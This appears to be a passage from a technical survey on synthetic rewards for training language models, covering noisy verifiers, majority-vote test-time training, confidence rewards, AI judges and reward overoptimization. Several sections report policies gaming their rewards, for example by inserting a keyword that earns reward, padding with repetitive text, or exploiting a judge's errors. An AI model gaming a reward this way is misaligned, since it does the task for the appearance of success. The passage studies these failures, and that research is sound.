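### When imperfect is good enough

The titles of the papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang appear to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two groups studied different kinds of error, and the derivation of $J$ supports this explanation. The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of earning the reward, which is true of random flips. Over many samples, each wrong answer fails to earn the reward more often than it earns it, and training does not favor one wrong answer over another.

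A wrong label breaks the assumption for one question, because one particular wrong answer to it is always rewarded. The average $J$ over the dataset can be well above zero even when $J$ is negative on the mislabelled questions. A keyword that earns the reward breaks the assumption for every question, and $J$ then changes as the policy does. If few of the early answers contain the keyword, the FPR is close to zero and $J$ is close to 1. Once all answers contain it, every wrong answer is rewarded, so the FPR is 100% and $J$ is zero.

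A verifier with a lower error rate before training can produce a worse policy. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted near misses and halved its accepted range, so that it accepted only answers on one side of the true value. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but the policy trained with it was worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

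Zhu and Kang go too far when they call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. Their audit found that a sixth of the supposedly wrong labels were right, which undermines the claim of robustness to wrong labels. They also object to Lv and colleagues' result on the grounds that real verifiers do not make errors at random, but this limits where the result applies rather than refuting it. The limit matters a great deal for synthetic rewards, because their errors can be systematic. A judge model that favors a certain opening phrase will do so every time, and if the most common answer to a question is wrong, a majority vote will reward it in every group, although unrelated errors on different questions may partly cancel. The findings of robustness to randomly flipped rewards are therefore the least likely to apply to tasks without gold labels.

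### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can undo the average effect of random errors. Solving the formula for the average reward for $c$ gives the corrected reward

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

In the hard-task example, an accepted answer gets $0.8/0.7$, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets $-0.2/0.7$, or −0.29. A right answer, accepted 90% of the time, then averages exactly 1, and a wrong answer averages 0. The correction also increases variance. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the randomness in each reward along with the signal, so the correction works worst where the verifier is weakest.

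GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards. This step would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply the correction afterward. When the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction then does little more than increase the step size. Egashira and colleagues describe one published method as effectively a change in the learning rate.

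According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed both this correction and a second one that needs only the false negative rate. The second method estimates this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In a test where the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the second method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for training without a correction. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models, but their method needs some gold labels to estimate the error rates.

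No correction of this type can repair a wrong label. When the right answer earns 0 and the popular mistake earns 1, a formula that treats all accepted answers alike and all rejected answers alike cannot rank the right answer higher. Zhu and Kang confirmed this with data in which half the labels were wrong. Even with the true error rates, which no developer would have, the second method of Cai and colleagues did no better overall than plain GRPO. Four other algorithms, with different rules for sampling and for limiting updates, did not consistently help either. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean labels.

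Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a policy can exploit, and there is little reason to expect them to work. The error rates would change while the developer was still estimating them, and a keyword that always earns the reward would still earn the highest corrected reward. Egashira and colleagues had some success by instead switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the rewarded keyword and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

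### The dispute over random rewards

A reward that depends only on a coin toss has an FPR and an FNR of 50%, so $J$ is zero and a policy should learn nothing. Shao and colleagues tested such a reward in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

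Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit stops unlikely tokens sooner, so training may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on mathematics problems.

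Plesner and colleagues show mathematically that the prediction of no learning at $J = 0$ fails with clipping, because the average update is no longer zero for a token whose probability has moved beyond the limit. But this update pulls the probability back towards the permitted range, which would not obviously make the model better at mathematics.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large the effect of clipping could be and concluded that clipping carries no useful signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, and suggest that the benefit depends on the model's initial strength. The Llama gains conflict with Shao and colleagues' findings, though the two groups used different models,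 prompts and settings.

A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorised many solutions, any training that makes its most likely answer even more likely could lead it to produce those solutions more often.

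The three explanations are partly compatible. Random rewards might bring out what Qwen2.5-Math retained from contaminated training data, and clipping is one way they might do so. The main evidence against contamination as a full explanation is that Chen and colleagues found gains in other model families, but their experiments also relied mostly on MATH-500. Oertell and colleagues (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, doubt there is much to explain. They attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and in their own experiments random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

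The sampling temperature used in an evaluation can produce such a gain. On the arithmetic task of Egashira and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% at the default temperature and 53.3% at a lower one, which makes the choice of each token less random. Training that only made the model more deterministic could therefore look like a large improvement on a test that samples at the default temperature. Greater determinism would not explain gains on tests that always take the most likely token.

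Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score in a Qwen model does not prove that a synthetic reward contains information about correctness. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain comes from training itself, and testing on problems published after the model's release would reduce the risk of contamination. These checks matter for much of the existing evidence, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

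## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

A majority-vote reward treats the policy's most common answer to a question as correct. This works if mistakes lead to many different answers while correct solutions all lead to the same one, but on hard questions the most common answer is often wrong.

### Training on a vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a reinforcement learning method on this idea. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. A training step goes as follows:

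1. The policy writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one and counts how often each final answer occurs.
3. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, a label that a model made and that training uses as if it were gold.
4. Every sample whose final answer matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other sample earns 0.
5. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the 64 samples.

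The updated policy votes again the next time the question comes up, so the labels can improve or get worse during training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, score changes for six models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

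Some of the gain probably came from tidier output rather than better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and used an average of 2,339 tokens per answer, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them with an average of 624 tokens. A model built for mathematics could presumably already solve more than a quarter of the easiest problems, so many of its early attempts may have run into the limit. Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 36.7 points from rewarding agreement, although the setups differ.

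### Preference pairs from votes

Votes can also order preference pairs. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sampled eight answers per question, chose one that gave the most common final answer and rejected one that gave the least common. They dropped questions on which the winner had less than half of the votes, and raised this threshold in the next round. Each remaining pair has a weight

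$$w = \frac{V(y_c) - V(y_r)}{k},$$

where $V$ is the number of votes for an answer and $k$ the number of samples. A pair with six votes against one has a weight of 0.625, and a pair with four against two has 0.25. The loss is the DPO loss times this weight, plus a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer.

After two rounds, Llama-3 8B solved 63.9% of the GSM8K test problems, up from 41.2%. Training on pairs built from gold answers gave 64.3%, SFT on the majority answers gave 56.7%, and training on pairs ranked by a separate reward model gave 50.1%. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%. Prasad and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using gold answers on a validation set, so the method still used some labels. The voting threshold removes the questions on which the policy's answers agree least, which are likely to be the hardest.

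### Rewarding confidence directly

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards work on any text, because they use only the probabilities that the policy assigns to tokens as it writes. Most of them are related to entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Rewarding a policy for lower entropy therefore trains it to concentrate probability on fewer tokens at each step.

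He et al. compared four such rewards against majority voting by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. In the table, $\pi_t$ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token generated there, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens.

| Reward | Formula | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
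| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetitive text |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |

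The failures result from how the rewards are calculated. Multiplying probabilities penalizes every additional token, so the policy learned to write less. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but repeating a phrase raises the average because the phrase becomes easy to predict after the policy has written it several times. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so the policy cannot earn the reward by padding or shortening its text.

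### Wrong labels with mostly right rewards

Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Four samples agree on a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 11 give various other wrong answers. The four samples' answer becomes the pseudo-label, so they are wrongly rewarded and the correct sample gets no reward. The remaining 11 also get no reward, as they would with the gold label, so 11 of the 16 rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

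Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works on AIME 2024. At the start, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. When the label is right, every reward is too, so about 87% of the rewards on the mislabelled problems must have been right. The model's answers were scattered. The most common one made up 16.6% of the samples on average, so a wrong label rewarded few of them.

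But the 92% overstates how informative the rewards were. The model solved 12.9% of these problems per attempt, so a reward of zero for every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and given it nothing to learn from. In the example with 16 samples, GRPO gives each of the four popular wrong answers an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer, including the only correct one, −0.58. Although lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong label, Youden's index $J$ is −0.27 on this question, which means wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones.

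### Why the majority keeps growing

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote training does to one question over time. They start from the same objective as DPO, with the penalty weight $\beta$, and use the current policy as the reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of every answer that agrees with the majority by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the samples, its share at the optimum is

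$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 2.72, and a majority answer with an initial share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over the next three rounds. The formula does not depend on the correct answer, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. They call this process sharpening because it strengthens the policy's existing preference. Real training takes only one gradient step towards each optimum, so the share grows more slowly than in the example. To check the assumptions, they trained separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer started with 7% to 15% of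 the samples, never changed, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The growth depends on the reference moving with the policy. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting policy, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice, a penalty towards a fixed reference is usually too weak to have this effect. He and colleagues tried one with $\beta = 0.005$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about $7 \times 10^{86}$, and it delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

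Confidence rewards seem to have a similar effect on single questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, training raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it was correct. In the other three, training changed whether the most likely answer was correct.

### Early gains and later collapse

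On the full DAPO-17k dataset, majority-vote training at first matched or slightly exceeded training with gold labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy on those problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting ended in decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

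Drawing more samples makes the vote more reliable, but it also sped up the collapse. With 32 samples per question the policy collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 within 220, and with eight it lasted a full pass through the data. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B lasted only about 40 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a strong reasoning model's solutions, stayed stable throughout.

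Across seven models, He and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how long a model lasts before collapsing and how much it gains from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. For this purpose, they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are right. They present the time to collapse as a test that requires no gold labels, but they determine whether a reward is right by comparing it with the gold one. Without gold labels, a developer sees only the majority-vote reward, which keeps rising as the policy collapses.

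#### Small datasets

When He and colleagues trained on datasets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, the policy collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well. The stability of training on small datasets may be why test-time training, which usually involves few questions, has produced many of the successes.

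He and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset changes only how the policy handles those particular problems. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy had moved about half as far from the starting model as it had after 600 steps on 512. A simple explanation is that GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all agree. The policy soon gave consistent answers to nearly all of the 32 problems, so little signal remained to change it further.

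The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps every label was wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. These gains could not have come from correct labels. The model may have learned to finish its answers and put them in the expected format. If so, some of the early gains in the other experiments also had little to do with the vote.

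#### Letting the policy check its own answers

As an alternative, He and colleagues tried a reward based on checking. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Finding the right expression can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base write expressions and then judge them against a list of conditions, and they used the models' verdicts as the reward.

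Both models did much better than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy produced expressions that it wrongly judged correct, but the rewards' accuracy later recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one of them.

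Countdown is a favorable case because a short program could do the same check without mistakes. The results are encouraging for tasks where the policy can check an answer far more reliably than it can find one, but proofs in ordinary prose may not be among them.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

Zuo and colleagues found that training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, while single attempts by the trained model were right 83.4% of the time. If training affected each question separately, as the sharpening theorem assumes, it could at best make the starting model's majority answer its usual one, so accuracy could not exceed that of the vote.

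*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. GRPO adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and makes one update to the weights they share. On two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 0.4% of the change in the policy's answer to it, and the other questions caused the rest. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but by a first-order estimate, the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

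#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that gold labels would give for a batch and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the one from majority votes. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage $\kappa$ is the fraction of the gold update that is lost, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, and it measures how far the update points away from the gold direction.

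The misdirection depends on how the errors add up. If 256 errors of equal length all point the same way, their sum is 256 times as long as one of them. If their directions are unrelated, the sum is only about 16 times as long, since it grows with the square root of the number. Gold gradients from different questions have a small shared component, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label and $B$ the batch size, and let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the errors of different questions and between their gold gradients. If errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, then

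$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Suppose half the labels are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, roughly the value for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ is 0.27 for a batch of 256 and 0.09 for one ten times as large. If the errors are as well aligned with each other as the gold gradients are ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), $R$ is 0.54 for the smaller batch and 0.50 for the larger one. Larger batches can therefore average out unrelated errors, however common, but not errors that share a direction.

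#### Measurements on five models

To find out which kind of error majority votes make, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every sampled answer. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have given on the same samples. Even two gold updates point in different directions when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and compared updates across them. Let $X$ be the cosine between a majority-vote update and a gold update, $Y$ that between two gold updates, and $Z$ that between two majority-vote updates. The ratio

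$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

corrects for the noise from having a limited number of questions. It estimates the cosine between the two updates in a very large batch, where 1 means the same direction.

| Model | Gold and gold ($Y$) | Vote and gold ($X$) | $c$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
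| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, the gradients from majority votes and gold labels pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. The vote's errors were about as unrelated to each other as the gradients from a random reward.

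The researchers also deliberately added errors to the gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left $c$ at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones lowered $c$ to 0.29. Flipping 30% by the same rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the gold update.

Self-certainty also favors one kind of answer on every question. Its $c$ was 0.90 on this model and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. After a correction for answer length, it was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. But a good initial direction does not guarantee stable training. He and colleagues found that self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly.

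These measurements are less informative about very hard tasks. Wilson and colleagues included only questions with both right and wrong samples, since the others provide no training signal for GRPO with gold labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this left 164 of 256 questions. When every sample is wrong, majority voting still rewards the most common answer. Adding the excluded questions back raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although $c$ remained close to 1. On a task that the policy almost never solves, all samples would be wrong for nearly every question, leaving hardly any gold signal to outweigh the errors.

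### Why the full runs still differ

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. The two updates stayed close and were only 14 degrees apart after 20 steps. Training with votes also corrected mistakes on questions outside the training data. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. The majority changed from correct to wrong on 3 of 68 problems.

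Training on gold labels nevertheless produced a better model than training on votes. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and by 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Training on votes mostly made the policy's single attempts agree with its majority answer, while training on gold labels also corrected many majority answers that had been wrong.

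Small errors can add up over many updates even if each update is nearly right. If errors at different steps were unrelated, their sum would grow with the square root of the number of steps, but over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, it grew slightly faster. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold-label updates. The policy also began to favor its own mistakes. Its majority-vote reward exceeded its true accuracy by 9 points at first and 15 later, while with gold labels the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Doubling the batch size did not clearly help, which suggests that misdirection within single updates was not the main problem.

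The vote also has to be retaken with the current policy as training proceeds. At step 20, labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (the majority was correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh labels.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues describe what happens to a single question in isolation, and Wilson and colleagues show that other questions usually influence it more. But Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, and most of the collapses that He and colleagues observed came much later. Nobody has measured whether errors begin to share a direction as a policy approaches collapse. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeatedly returns to the same questions, but the runs on 32 problems stayed stable through hundreds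 of passes over each problem, so repetition alone is not enough to cause collapse.

### When the correct answer is in the minority

On hard questions the majority answer is usually wrong, and drawing more samples makes it wrong more often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong label. Either the policy's most likely answer is wrong, or it is right but loses the vote by chance. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 60% of the time. The correct answer then wins the vote 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 95% with 63. If the policy gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, it wins 21% of the time with 15 samples and about 5% with 63. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to select the policy's most likely answer, even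 when that answer is wrong.

Under the sharpening formula, a correct minority answer could quickly become rare. In the example with 16 samples, the wrong majority answer has a 25% share and the correct answer 6.25%, so a new set of 16 samples has a 64% chance of containing a correct one. After three rounds with $\beta = 1$ and no influence from other questions, the majority answer's share rises to 87% and the correct answer's falls to about 1.1%, which reduces that chance to 16%. If a developer bought the gold label at that point, the policy would rarely produce an answer that earned the reward.

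Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed such losses in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On problems that the policy got wrong throughout training or had lost by the end, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early on but almost none in the last third of training. The drop is partly a result of selecting problems that ended badly, but the high starting share means that the policy often had the right answer and training removed it. The policy rarely recovered on problems where its performance had declined. The loss came sooner on harder datasets and was smaller in stronger models.

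Gains also shrink as problems get harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and by 16.8 on the hardest. The model had started with similar accuracy on both, 25.9% and 22.3%.

Several groups have tried to make the vote less decisive. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything except the winning answer, so a correct answer that narrowly loses receives no more reward than a nonsensical one. It bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers instead.

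Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, treat an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and mark some other answers as wrong so that the policy can rule them out. Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of questions with scattered votes when training on preference pairs. Their method matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

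All three approaches are cautious when the policy's answers disagree, but the policy can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that detecting such a mistake generally requires outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such information by checking answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. A proof checker or a small number of purchased gold labels can serve the same purpose.

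## Judges and rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no proof checker and no final answer that a program could count votes on. For these tasks, developers usually have a language model judge each answer.

### AI labels in place of human ones

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how the AI company Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles in plain English. One was to choose whichever of two answers a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give.

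In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, using randomly chosen principles. Bai and colleagues used SFT to train another model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chose the less harmful one according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities as labels, such as 60–40 for a close call, which worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

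Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at similar levels of helpfulness. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the earlier labelers had often rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in what counted as a good answer.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF) more closely. They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, using either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, and then used these reward models to train much smaller PaLM 2 policies. For summaries, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels.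 For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither policy was significantly better in direct comparisons. On prompts that invited harmful replies, 88% of answers were harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% with SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

PaLM 2 L agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, while human annotators agree with each other on an estimated 73% to 77%. The comparison favours the model because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human annotator was confident. A labeller the same size as the policy agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time.

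Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a preview of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, gives the rule of thumb that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. Lee and colleagues also chose tasks that most people can judge. Their results show that a model can replace people on such judgements, but not that it can rank attempts at a problem nobody has solved.

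### Scoring answers during training

For DPO, a judge can label a fixed set of pairs before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the judge, or a reward model trained on its labels, scores new answers at every step, and the policy moves towards answers that are scored too highly.

Suppose that the judge gives one undeserved point to answers with a certain feature, that 2% of the policy's answers have it, and that training follows the sharpening formula for majority votes with $\beta = 1$. Each round multiplies the odds of the feature by 2.72, so its share rises to 5%, 13%, 29% and then 53% in four rounds. Someone who checked the judge on 100 answers before training would have found only about two of these errors.

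Lee and colleagues avoided staleness, their term for a reward model's loss of reliability as the policy changes, by having the judge score each new answer directly. The judge gives a probability $P(i)$ to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to 8 produces a reward of 7.4 before rescaling.

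Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained by direct scoring over summaries from one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. The judge was the same size in both cases. On helpful dialogue, the starting policy was also the judge, and the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's 66% of the time. Direct scoring keeps the judge's full ability available throughout training, but the policy can still exploit the judge's errors.

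### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too strongly against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then trained policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models.

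As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average log-ratio $h$ over the policy's own answers. The gold score, starting from zero, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

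where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and is back at zero when $d$ reaches 7.4. A policy trained that far would be no better than the one it started from.

They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks whichever of $n$ answers the reward model scores highest. The gold score then followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$, with different constants. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

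Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. Larger policies did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

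Overoptimization also occurs when models train on fixed preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reward model overoptimization also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. In Constitutional AI, too much training made some models overly harsh or led them to add the same reassuring phrases to most answers.

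### How a rubric becomes a reward

A single score for overall quality leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric spells this out criterion by criterion. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With a single criterion, that the final answer matches the key, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

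In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics of this kind for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full dose without a warning. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but leaves out the calculation and the patient's details.

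| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | – | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | – | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | – |
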